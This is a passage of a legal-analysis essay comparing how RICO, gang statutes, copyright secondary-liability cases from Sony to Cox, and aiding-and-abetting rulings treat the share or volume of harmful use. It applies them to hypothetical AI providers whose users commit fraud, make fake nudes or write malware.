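The Supreme Court first explained what makes separate crimes a pattern in 1989, in a case where a business group proposed something close to a share standard. Customers of Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, alleged that between 1980 and 1986 it had bribed members of the Minnesota commission that set its rates. The alleged bribes included cash, meals, airline tickets and discussions of future jobs, and the customers said the commission had approved excessive rates as a result. The lower courts dismissed the suit because they thought a pattern required several schemes, and the alleged bribes were all part of one.

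The National Association of Manufacturers, which then had more than 13,000 member companies, filed a brief on Northwestern Bell's side. Its complaint was that plaintiffs were using RICO's triple damages to turn ordinary commercial disputes into racketeering cases. They filed more than 1,000 private RICO suits in 1986, a year in which the Justice Department approved only 120 criminal RICO indictments. The association wanted courts to require that the crimes be "typical and characteristic" of the way the defendant operates. Jurors would consider, among other things, how much of the defendant's business the crimes involved and how the proceeds compared with its lawful income. One of the lawyers on the brief was Mark Levy, who had told the Court seven years earlier that the proportion was irrelevant. (He had been talking about the enterprise then, not the pattern, and he now had a different client.)

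The association combined a share standard with something closer to a volume standard. It accepted that a defendant with lawful income could still be liable for numerous crimes over a significant period that brought in substantial money. But it wanted courts to dismiss a case in which employees in one division of a large corporation had mailed misleading documents two or more times. It also thought the suit against Northwestern Bell should fail, because nobody could plausibly allege that the company typically did business by bribery.

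The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* argued for a much lower standard, under which a pattern exists whenever the crimes are not isolated or sporadic.

In *H. J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co* (1989), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to revive a racketeering suit. Justice Brennan's majority opinion requires a pattern to have both relationship and continuity. Crimes are related if, for example, they have similar purposes, participants, victims or methods. A plaintiff can prove continuity by showing related crimes over a substantial period, and a few weeks or months is not enough. The plaintiff can instead prove a threat that the crimes will continue. Brennan's example is a hoodlum who sells shopkeepers "insurance" against broken windows and promises to come back every month for the premium. A few such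 visits close together can be enough. A plaintiff can also establish the threat by proving that the crimes are "a regular way of conducting defendant's ongoing legitimate business".

That phrase sounds like the association's test, but the two can give different results when a large business commits a few crimes regularly. Suppose a builder completes 400 honest jobs a year and bribes a planning inspector every spring. Bribery is a regular part of how the firm gets permits, though it is not typical of the firm's work. Northwestern Bell was similar, since nearly all of its work was connecting telephone calls. The association's test would have ended the case, but Brennan thought that frequent bribes over at least six years might be enough. He did not address the association's proposed factors individually. He grouped the association with others who wanted to confine RICO to organized crime or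 something like it, and found no support for such a limit in the statute's text.

Brennan would not count schemes because the number depends on how one describes the conduct. Bribing five commissioners before a vote on rates could be one scheme or five, and he saw no correct level of description. Anyone who tries to measure the criminal share of a business will have the same trouble. Northwestern Bell's alleged bribes were presumably a tiny share of its spending, but if they raised everyone's rates, they inflated nearly every bill it sent.

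Justice Scalia, writing for four justices, agreed with the result but found the majority's guidance about as helpful as "life is a fountain". He thought it too vague for a statute that can send people to prison, though he admitted that he could not offer a clearer reading. He pointed out that, under the majority's rule, RICO does not cover a gang that commits extortion in New York on Monday, Chicago on Tuesday and San Francisco on Wednesday, carries on for the rest of the week and then disbands for good. A high count of crimes is therefore not enough either. Even if all the millions of images that Grok posted in nine days had been listed crimes, they would not have formed a pattern without a threat of more.

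### Crime as an occupation, and crime on a large scale

California's gang statute comes closer to a share standard. It lengthens sentences for felonies that benefit a "criminal street gang", which must have crimes listed in the statute as one of its "primary activities". *In re Say Sengpadychith* (2001) arose from a shooting in San Jose. The trial judge had not told jurors to decide whether the Triple S gang met the "primary activities" test. The California Supreme Court held that this finding is an element of the sentence enhancement, and that jurors may count the shooting itself as evidence.

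The same decision explains what "primary" means, in a passage quoted by a later appeal ruling that Alexi, a legal research company, excerpts. Crime must be one of the group's "chief" or "principal" occupations, and occasional crimes by members do not count. The court wanted to exclude police departments and environmental groups, whose members sometimes break the same laws. Assault is not the occupation of a big-city police force, even though its officers might commit more assaults in a year than a small gang does.

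This test compares a group's crimes with everything else it does, but it involves no percentage. A group can have several primary activities, so crime need not be the largest. Prosecutors don't have to measure the group's other activities. They can rely on evidence that members repeatedly commit the listed crimes, or on a police expert's opinion. In an earlier case, *People v. Gardeley*, it was enough that an expert named drug dealing and witness intimidation as the gang's main activities. A similar test would easily cover Provider A and would leave out B and probably C, the specialist coding service with a 2% share. It would give little guidance on a provider whose harmful share was 15%.

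Congress used a volume test for illegal gambling businesses in another part of the 1970 Act that contained RICO. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of illegal gambling businesses*, the business must break state or local law and involve at least five people who run, finance or own it. It must also either operate for more than 30 days or take in $2,000 in a single day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Syndicated Gambling*, part of its manual for prosecutors, tells them to pursue only businesses "of major proportions". The $2,000 threshold has not changed since 1970, although prices have risen about eightfold, so it now excludes far fewer card games than Congress intended.

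A business's lawful income does not affect whether it meets these thresholds. The gambling in *United States v. Boss* took place in a dice room behind a dance hall with a live band, and the offence does not depend on how the dice money compared with the cover charges. A volume threshold works here because state law already makes the gambling illegal, so the threshold only has to separate out the operations big enough for federal prosecution. A legislature that banned undressing apps could likewise reserve its heaviest penalties for the large ones. But applied to B, the same thresholds would catch a lawful company because it has many users.

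### What would make a provider a racketeer

Most providers fall outside RICO because it requires the defendant to conduct the enterprise's affairs. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the Supreme Court held that this means taking part in the "operation or management" of the enterprise. An accounting firm had audited a farmers' cooperative and valued its fuel plant in a way that made the cooperative look solvent when it probably was not. After the cooperative went bankrupt, people who had lent it money sued the accountants under RICO. The Court found that the accountants had not taken part in running the cooperative. An outsider can meet the test, for example by bribing managers to follow its instructions, but supplying a business with a service, even a badly flawed one it depends on, is different from helping to run it.

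A provider is usually in the accountants' position. When a fraudster asks B for a convincing letter and sends it to a thousand pensioners, B does not choose the victims, collect the money or share a plan with the fraudster. B has not committed wire fraud either, since that requires an intent to defraud. If B's harmful uses rose from 100,000 a month to ten million, B would still have no part in running the crimes and no intent to defraud in any of the new cases. The same analysis applies to A, although its 80% share would help a prosecutor persuade a jury that the owners wanted the crimes to happen. Provider D, which released an open-weight model and never sees how people use it, is even further from managing anyone's crimes.

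The position changes when people inside the provider join in. Suppose C's sales director learns that some of its best customers are ransomware gangs. Every month for three years, the director has C's engineers adapt the gangs' programs to get past antivirus software, in return for a cut of the ransoms. The director is now helping to commit extortion and is using C to do it. The monthly arrangement could make it a regular way of conducting C's business, and it would be no defence that 98% of C's requests were harmless. The likeliest defendants would be the director and any colleagues who knew, because courts require the person charged with the main offence to be distinct from the enterprise. To charge C itself, prosecutors would have to define the enterprise as something wider, such as C and the gangs together. (When a supplier's help amounts to aiding a customer's crime is a separate question,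 which courts have mostly faced outside RICO.)

A provider could also help to direct a customer's operation, say by picking targets or deciding how to split the proceeds. Conspiracy law covers somewhat more conduct. In *Salinas v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people who agree to further a racketeering scheme can be guilty even if they never agree to commit two of the listed crimes themselves. But they must still agree to further the crimes, and a customer does not make such an agreement with B by accepting its terms of service and paying 20 dollars a month.

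The offence of investing racketeering income has a similar limit. Some of B's subscription fees certainly come from fraudsters, and B spends them on data centres. RICO makes that an offence only if B took part in the crimes "as a principal", a term that includes people who deliberately help to commit them.

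## How copyright courts weighed the share of infringing use, from the video recorder to Cox

Racketeering law sets no minimum share of crime, but copyright judges have argued since the 1980s about how much of a product's use must be lawful to protect its supplier from liability. The harmful use in these cases is infringement, such as copying a song without the owner's permission or a legal excuse. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the courts developed a form of secondary liability called contributory infringement. They have mostly discussed the share of use that is lawful rather than the share that infringes.

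### Sony and the 9%

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use, because Betamax owners were taping the studios' programmes from television. An appeals court held Sony liable, partly because it thought infringement was the machine's most conspicuous or major use. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1984 by five votes to four. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor then reconsidered.

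Justice Stevens's majority opinion borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that sells a staple article, meaning an ordinary product that also has noninfringing uses, is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Sony could likewise sell its recorder as long as the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Stevens also called these uses "commercially significant" but declined to say how much use was enough.

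In the video recorder case, the Court had a survey showing that roughly 9% of all recordings were of religious, educational and sports programmes whose owners did not object, according to Justice Breyer (2005) in a later case, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*. A much higher percentage of people with a recorder had taped an authorised programme at least once, so counting people instead of recordings would have made the machine look far more lawful.

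Most owners used the Betamax for time-shifting, which means taping a programme to watch later. The majority also held that this was often fair use, a legal excuse for copying, even if the programme's owner objected. That holding raised the lawful share of recordings from about 9% to probably most of them, though people used the machine just as before. The case can therefore be read in two ways. One reading is that the 9% was enough by itself, so a company could safely sell a product that people used to infringe nine times out of ten. The other is that the ruling depended on fair use and so protected only a product with mainly lawful uses.

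### Napster's 87%

Napster let people search one another's computers for music and copy it without paying. The songs passed directly between users, but Napster ran a central index of the file names. Chief Judge Patel wrote in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000) that users were sharing about 10,000 files a second and that the company expected to have 75 million users by the end of 2000.

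The record companies suing Napster hired a statistician, Ingram Olkin, who drew 1,150 files at random from more than 550,000. He found that 87% belonged to the plaintiffs or other copyright holders. Judge Patel's opinion calls his data a "download database", but the Supreme Court later described the 87% as a share of the files available on Napster, so it is unclear from the opinions whether he measured the files people downloaded or the files they offered. Patel also found that virtually all Napster users were swapping copyrighted files. The share of infringing use was therefore about 87% when counted by file and close to 100% when counted by user.

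Napster argued that it helped new artists find an audience. It had a database of 19,440 artists' names, and 232 files in the sample matched one of them. But the database included established stars such as Britney Spears and Nirvana. After the recording industry's analyst removed them, 14 files by 11 new artists were left, or 1.2% of the sample. Judge Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music.

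The appeals court agreed that the record companies would probably win, but it narrowed her order. Ochoa explains that under its ruling, Napster was contributorily liable only if it received reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files and failed to act. This was closer to a controls standard than a share standard, since Napster could use its index to find and block the files it knew about. Napster could not comply with the revised order, and it shut down.

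### Grokster's uncertain 10%

Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that let users' computers search each other without a central index, so neither company could see which files people copied. In this respect they resembled Provider D, whose open-weight model runs on other people's machines. According to the Supreme Court's opinions (reproduced by FindLaw), people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and were sharing billions of files a month.

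Film studios and record companies, led by MGM, sued Grokster, and they too hired Olkin. He found that 75% of the files available through Grokster were infringing and another 15% probably were. He did not have enough information to identify the remaining 10% or say whether they infringed.

That 10% could mean a very large number of lawful uses. At the oral argument in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), Justice Stevens pointed to a figure in the companies' brief of some 2.6 billion legitimate uses. Donald Verrilli, the studios' lawyer, replied that such a figure came from assuming every unidentified file was lawful, and that it was "big only because the overall activity is so big". If 2.6 billion was a tenth of all uses, the other nine-tenths came to more than 23 billion.

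The justices also saw that nobody can measure a product's share of infringing use before it has any users. Justice Souter asked how the inventor of the iPod could have known in advance that most owners would not fill it with pirated music. Justice Scalia asked if a new company would get ten years to build its lawful business. Paul Clement, arguing for the government in support of the studios, suggested that a supplier should be safe under *Sony* if less than 50% of use was infringing. Above 50%, he said, it might be liable if enough evidence showed that it was targeting infringing uses. He wanted courts to be very forgiving towards new technologies.

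### Breyer and Ginsburg on what counts as substantial

All nine justices ruled against the software companies in June 2005, but the six who discussed whether the software passed the *Sony* test split three to three.

Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor, thought it did. He treated Olkin's unidentified 10% as apparently lawful and found it very similar to the 9% in *Sony*. Witnesses had described authorised songs by bands such as Wilco and Pearl Jam, free electronic books and public-domain software. Breyer conceded that 10% might not be enough if it were "fixed for all time". But he stressed the word "capable", which he read as covering uses that will plausibly develop later. He expected people to share more research, historical recordings and photographs, just as the film rental business had developed around the video recorder. On his reading, a supplier is liable only if people will use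 its product "almost exclusively" to infringe, or if it actively encourages them to.

Breyer worried mainly that a stricter test would burden inventors, who would have to produce business plans and forecasts in court and could owe up to $30,000 for each work infringed if they guessed the outcome wrong. He also doubted that judges could predict how a technology would develop. He found it harder to say whether a stricter test would help copyright owners more than it hurt technology. He thought the case for change was weak because owners had other remedies, such as suing the people who copied their work. Suing the person responsible is less useful to a victim whose forged nude photograph came from an anonymous account.

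Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, thought the evidence of lawful use, much of it anecdotal, was too thin to decide the matter without a trial. The film archivist Richard Prelinger had signed a statement welcoming people who shared his films through Grokster, but when a lawyer asked him under oath what he understood Grokster to be, he answered, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Ginsburg also refused to count unidentified files as lawful. She pointed out that the plaintiffs in *Sony* had owned well below 10% of television programming, whereas Olkin had found that MGM and its fellow plaintiffs owned or controlled 75% of the files on Grokster.

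Ginsburg's most important argument was that even a very large number of lawful copies might not amount to substantial lawful use, because they could be "dwarfed" by the total number of copies. In her view, Grokster could not rely on an absolute number. The same reasoning helps Provider B, the general assistant, whose 100,000 harmful requests a month are a tiny share of its 10 billion total. A lawyer who used this argument against Grokster and then cited the 100,000 requests against B would need to explain why the absolute number matters only in B's case. One possible explanation is that the share is evidence of what a product is for, while the count measures how much damage it does.

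Ginsburg also criticised the lower courts for confusing the uses of Grokster's software with the uses of peer-to-peer technology in general. Confusing the two gives the wrong denominator for the share of infringing use. The owner of an undressing app would make the same mistake if they defended the app by pointing to everything people do with image generators.

### Why the majority decided on inducement

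The studios had asked the Court to hold that *Sony* does not protect a product that people use "principally" to infringe. Souter, writing for all nine justices, declined to add "a more quantified description of the point of balance". The appeals court had treated *Sony* as a defence even for a company that set out to cause infringement, and correcting that error was enough to decide the appeal. The three-to-three split suggests that the justices would have struggled to agree on a number anyway.

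Souter instead adopted the rule of inducement, under which someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever the device's lawful uses. The distributor must have shown that object by clear words or other active steps. There was plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement asking where Napster's users went "when the lights went off", and an executive wrote of capturing 32 million of them. Grokster and StreamCast both helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films.

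Neither company had tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as more people used their software. Souter counted these facts as further evidence of intent, but said neither would be enough by itself to make a company liable.

Liability for inducement does not depend on the share of use that infringes. At the argument, Souter asked Verrilli if his case would be the same if only 10% of use was infringing instead of 90%. Verrilli said the part about active encouragement would be the same. By the same logic, an AI provider that advertised its service to fraudsters could not defend itself by showing that 99% of its customers were honest.

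Souter treated the volume of infringement mainly as a reason for having secondary liability. When a great many people infringe, he wrote, a copyright owner may find it impossible to pursue them all, and suing the distributor may be the only practical alternative. He called the probable scope of infringement "staggering", but scale could not make Grokster liable without proof that it meant to promote infringement.

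At oral argument, Scalia had pointed out a weakness in this approach. A successor to Grokster could set up the same system, knowing how people would use it, without encouraging anyone to infringe. Clement agreed that this was potentially right and said it was why the *Sony* test still needed a role.

### Lime Wire: files offered and files requested

Souter also noted that Olkin's figures showed little about which files people downloaded. A hard disk may hold thousands of obscure files that nobody wants. In a later case against LimeWire, another file-sharing program, the record companies' statistician measured both the files people offered and the files they requested.

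*Expert Report of Dr. Richard Waterman* describes how Waterman sampled the files shared on LimeWire. For a week, a team in five American cities ran LimeWire, picked users at random from search results and listed everything those users were sharing. After removing duplicates, the team had the digital fingerprints of about 6.9 million files. Waterman drew files at random from this list, and the team downloaded them, discarding any that contained viruses or appeared to be child pornography, until it had 1,800 to classify.

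The team dropped 26 of these as spam, fakes or pornography. Of the other 1,774, it classed 774 as confirmed infringing, 870 as highly likely to be infringing and 56 as highly likely to be lawful. It could not determine the status of 74. Waterman concluded that 92.7% of the files on offer were, or probably were, unauthorised.

To measure demand, the team then offered the same files to LimeWire users for another week and logged every attempt to download them, without sending any files. It recorded 1,625 requests for files whose status it had determined, and 1,606 (98.8%) were for infringing files. The lawful share was 1.2% of requests, compared with 3.2% of files, presumably because people requested hit songs more often than the other files on users' computers.

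Waterman gave margins of error of 1.2 percentage points for the files and 0.5 for the requests. These margins cover only sampling error, not mistakes in classification, and more than half the files he counted as infringing were ones the team judged "highly likely" to be so.

In *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC*, Judge Wood (2010) admitted the study as evidence. LimeWire objected that the record companies had helped to design and run it, that the categories were improper, and that the team should not have left out the 26 files. Wood found nothing wrong with the companies' help and noted that other courts had accepted nearly identical categories. Counting all 26 files as lawful would have lowered the infringing share only to 91.3%. LimeWire had offered no study of its own.

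In May 2010 Wood held LimeWire liable for inducement without a trial. She ruled for neither side on the separate claim of contributory infringement, so even with a share of 98.8% the record companies did not win that claim without a trial. An inducement rule works best against companies that leave evidence of bad intent. The legal blog post *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement* observes that much of this evidence against LimeWire dated from before 2005, and that newer file-sharing companies, having learned from *Grokster*, would not leave any.

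| Case | Unit | Infringing, or probably so | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* | recordings made | disputed; about 9% were authorised | not liable |
| *Napster* | files | 87% | injunction, then closure |
| *Grokster* | files offered | 90% | sent back to the lower court on inducement |
| *Lime Wire* | files offered | 92.7% | liable for inducement |
| *Lime Wire* | download requests | 98.8% | liable for inducement |

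The percentages rise down the table, but they do not explain the results. Napster lost on appeal because it knew that specific files on its system were infringing, and LimeWire lost because it intended its software to be used for infringement.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. A group of music companies led by Sony Music hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected people sharing copyrighted songs and traced them to their internet connections. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices. Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend them, and to consider ending their service after 13 notices. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

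The music companies argued from volume and knowledge, saying that Cox had received many notices, knew which accounts they concerned, and kept serving those accounts because it wanted the revenue. They did not need to show that infringement was a large share of what people did on Cox's network, and it probably was not. Even if every notice had concerned a different subscriber, the notices would have covered only 2.7% of subscribers, though that is a poor measure of all infringement because MarkMonitor looked only for its clients' works and many subscribers received several notices. A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

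On 25 March 2026 the justices unanimously reversed that ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes, so Sony could prove neither.

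The "tailored" test keeps an extreme form of the share standard, since a plaintiff can win on it only if the service has almost no lawful use, actual or potential. Thomas gave no percentage, but he relied on *Sony*, in which 9% authorised recording was enough to avoid liability if Breyer read the case correctly. Provider A would benefit if courts applied this test to AI misuse. A fifth of the requests to its undressing app are harmless, more than twice the share of authorised recordings in *Sony*, so the app might not count as tailored to harm. A victim would probably do better to argue that A's advertisements induced the misuse.

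The ruling also means that a high volume of infringement does not make a provider liable, even when the provider knows about it. The 163,148 notices were evidence that Cox knew people were infringing, but Thomas held that a provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. Even ten times as many notices would not have proved intent, though they would have been stronger evidence of knowledge.

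The *Cox* test is not a controls standard either, because Cox's warnings helped it only by showing that it had not encouraged infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had offered internet companies something like a controls standard. It gives a provider a "safe harbor", or protection from secondary liability, if the provider adopts and reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use this defence because an earlier court decision had found its policy inadequate. But failing to qualify does not make a provider liable, and after *Cox* an access provider faces little risk of secondary liability.

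### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated material, or to a customer who says another provider cut him off for piracy.

In her website example, 100% of what the customer does on the site is infringing, and the provider knows it. The provider still escapes liability because the majority looked at the service as a whole. Provider B's harmful share would also depend on whether it was measured by account or across the service. If 500 accounts made all of its 100,000 harmful requests, B could identify those accounts and find that they did little else, yet the harmful share of the whole service would still be 0.001%.

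Sotomayor would have kept open a claim for aiding and abetting, drawing on a 2023 ruling about terrorists' use of Twitter. She reasoned that a court can sometimes infer that a supplier intended a wrong if it went ahead knowing the wrong was substantially certain to follow. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a coffee shop or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers, and not the person who infringed. An AI provider that runs its own service can often read the offending request and link it to an account, so it would be more exposed to liability than Cox under Sotomayor's approach. Under the majority's approach, that extra knowledge would make no difference by itself.

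Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, makes the related criticism that Thomas failed to deal with the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and had no further dealings with the buyer, whereas Cox has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can cut them off when it learns what they are doing. D's position is like Sony's once a stranger has downloaded its model, while B's is like Cox's. Ochoa also points out that Thomas took the "tailored" test from Ginsburg's *Grokster* concurrence, which represented the views of three justices, did not contain the word, and did not limit liability to two routes.

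### Only copyright

*Cox* binds courts only in copyright cases. A judge hearing a negligence suit over AI-written malware, or a claim by the victim of a fake nude, does not have to follow it, though defendants will surely cite it. Trademark law, by contrast, holds a supplier liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing, which is close to the rule the Court rejected for copyright. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule and courts to disagree about it.

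Even within copyright, the decision covers only contributory infringement. A company can still be vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charged per image might find it harder to use that defence.

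In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the *Cox* ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material, and notes that Congress could change the rule by amending the Copyright Act. The ruling does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself, so an AI provider could still be liable if a court decided that it, rather than the user, had made the copy.

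## How courts treat platforms and suppliers that know some customers do harm

Outside copyright, where *Cox* does not apply, someone who wants to hold a company responsible for its customers' acts can usually try to prove that it aided and abetted them or conspired with them. Neither claim requires a minimum share or volume of harmful use. Courts treat quantity as evidence, because a very large order can show what the seller must have known about the buyer and sometimes what the seller wanted. Quantity is usually much stronger evidence when it concerns one customer than when it concerns all of them.

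### Morphine for a doctor and sugar for the stills

Direct Sales, a drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, sold by mail to doctors and druggists, mostly in small towns. One customer, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina community of about 2,000 people and was supplying morphine to addicts and dealers. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court cited testimony that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. In late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine a year.

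The company appealed its conviction for conspiring with Tate, arguing that it had only made lawful sales on the official order forms, even if it knew what he was doing with the tablets. The Court upheld the conviction and relied on more than the amount sold. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source and asked it to stop listing lots of 5,000 tablets. The company did so but kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at a discount. Tate once ordered 1,000 half-grain and 100 quarter-grain tablets on a single form, and the company sent the 1,000 and told him to reorder the rest separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he think of his future needs and use the discounts, and three days later he ordered another 1,000.

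Narcotics brought in only about 15% of Direct Sales' revenue, so the company might well have escaped liability under a share standard applied to its whole business. The Court instead compared Tate's orders with what one honest doctor could use. It also noted that the country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers, yet about 27% of the 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were customers of Direct Sales. That percentage is a share of convicted doctors rather than of the company's customers. It would be unremarkable for a company with a quarter of the market, but Direct Sales had annual sales of only $300,000 to $350,000.

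The U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result three years earlier in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Five men sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors showed that sugar sales had risen while the stills were running. One seller had refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". The Court found the evidence about sales volume "too vague and inconclusive" to show that the men knew of the distillers' conspiracy. It also held that knowing a buyer would use the goods illegally did not make the seller a conspirator.

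In *Direct Sales*, the Court explained why the quantity sold is stronger evidence against a seller of a restricted drug than against a seller of an ordinary product. Anyone may buy sugar, so a grocer who advertises it at a low price will sell more of it for lawful use. Lawful demand for morphine is almost fixed, so a discount on bulk orders mainly supplies the black market. Even with restricted goods, the Court accepted that sellers could sometimes keep supplying a buyer they knew to be breaking the law, as long as they did not encourage the purchases.

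Most of what Provider B's general assistant does is like selling sugar. But suppose someone uses one account to request 5,000 versions of a bank's security warning every month, each with a different link for customers to enter their passwords. Hardly any honest user needs that, just as no honest country doctor needed as many tablets as Tate bought. B's other 10 billion requests would not make the account less suspicious.

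### Twitter's billion other users

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but removed too little ISIS material.

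The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Thomas took a three-part test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, an earlier appeals court decision. Someone must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in an illegal activity, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The family had alleged enough to meet the first two parts but not the third. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other.

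Thomas found very little that tied the companies to the attack. ISIS had opened accounts as anyone could, and the recommendation algorithms matched its videos with likely viewers as they did all other content. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the shooting. Their case therefore rested on the companies' failure to remove ISIS, which Thomas called passive nonfeasance. The family could not identify any duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers after discovering that they were using it for illegal ends.

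In *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, Howe quotes Thomas's description of the companies as keeping their distance from ISIS and taking little interest in it, just as they did with their "billion-plus other users". Thomas's point was that ISIS got the same treatment as everyone else. That could be equally true of a platform with a thousand users, so his argument doesn't depend on terrorists being a small share of users, though it can sound as if it does. But if 400 of the thousand belonged to ISIS, a judge would find it harder to believe that the owner was indifferent.

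The scale of the alleged help counted against the family. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack worldwide, and Thomas took this as a sign that it was too broad. He also criticised the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies had culpably joined in.

Thomas allowed claims about a whole series of crimes in one situation, where a defendant's role in an illegal enterprise is "so systemic and intentional" that it aids every act the enterprise commits. In *Halberstam*, for example, a burglar's partner had for years kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods, and the court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she was not there. Thomas did not say how many transactions or accounts would make a platform's help systemic. The *Halberstam* facts suggest that the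 platform would have to do work for the criminals that it did not do for the general public.

One allegation came closer to that. The family said Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos on YouTube for a programme that shares advertising revenue with the people who post them. But they did not say how much money ISIS received, how many accounts Google approved or what the videos contained. Figures would have helped them because they were alleging a specific act of assistance, and the court needed to know how substantial it was. Justice Jackson, who joined the opinion, stressed that it was narrow and that different allegations might lead to a different result.

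### Mexico and the unnamed gun dealers

Mexico tried to use the opening for systemic help when it sued seven American gun manufacturers. It alleged that they made more than 68% of the American guns trafficked into the country, or between 342,000 and 597,000 guns a year. A federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, but it has an exception for makers that knowingly violate a law on the sale or marketing of guns. To fit this exception, Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers, mainly by continuing to supply dealers they knew were breaking the law.

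Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in June 2025, rejected Mexico's lawsuit against gun manufacturers (quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). She had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them. But an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal misuse of its goods, even if it knows that misuse will occur "in some fraction of cases". Because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, it had to plausibly allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

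Mexico's own complaint made that difficult. Mexico said the manufacturers sold to everyone, including rogue dealers, on equivalent terms. It did not account for the independent distributors who buy from the manufacturers and sell to the dealers, and it gave no reason to think the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers. Mexico did not name the rogue dealers, and it acknowledged that government agencies only sporadically told companies which dealers had sold guns found at Mexican crime scenes. Kagan contrasted this with Direct Sales, which knew Tate, had received a warning about doctors like him and pressed him to buy more.

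She also rejected an argument based on the product's design. Mexico complained that the manufacturers made military-style rifles that the cartels liked, but many ordinary Americans buy the same rifles legally. A specialist coding service such as Provider C could respond similarly if its best features appealed to both security engineers and ransomware gangs.

Some AI providers could argue more easily than others that they are as far from the crimes as the gun makers were. Provider D is even further away, since strangers download its open-weight model without buying anything from it. B deals with its users directly, so it could not easily claim that it had no way to identify the offenders. But if B sells access to another company that builds an app, that company stands between B and the app's users, much as the distributors stood between the manufacturers and the dealers.

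When the Court ruled against Mexico, it did not decide whether the manufacturers were careless, because the Act barred an ordinary negligence claim. The Act does not protect AI providers, and a victim who sues a provider for negligence doesn't have to prove that the provider took part in the crime.

### Three fakes in every four

In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York did not hold eBay liable for its sellers' trademark infringement, despite a high share of counterfeits in one product category. The court considered figures from the jeweller Tiffany, which had bought and inspected goods described as Tiffany on eBay in 2004 and 2005. Tiffany found that 73.1% of the first batch and 75.5% of the second were counterfeit.

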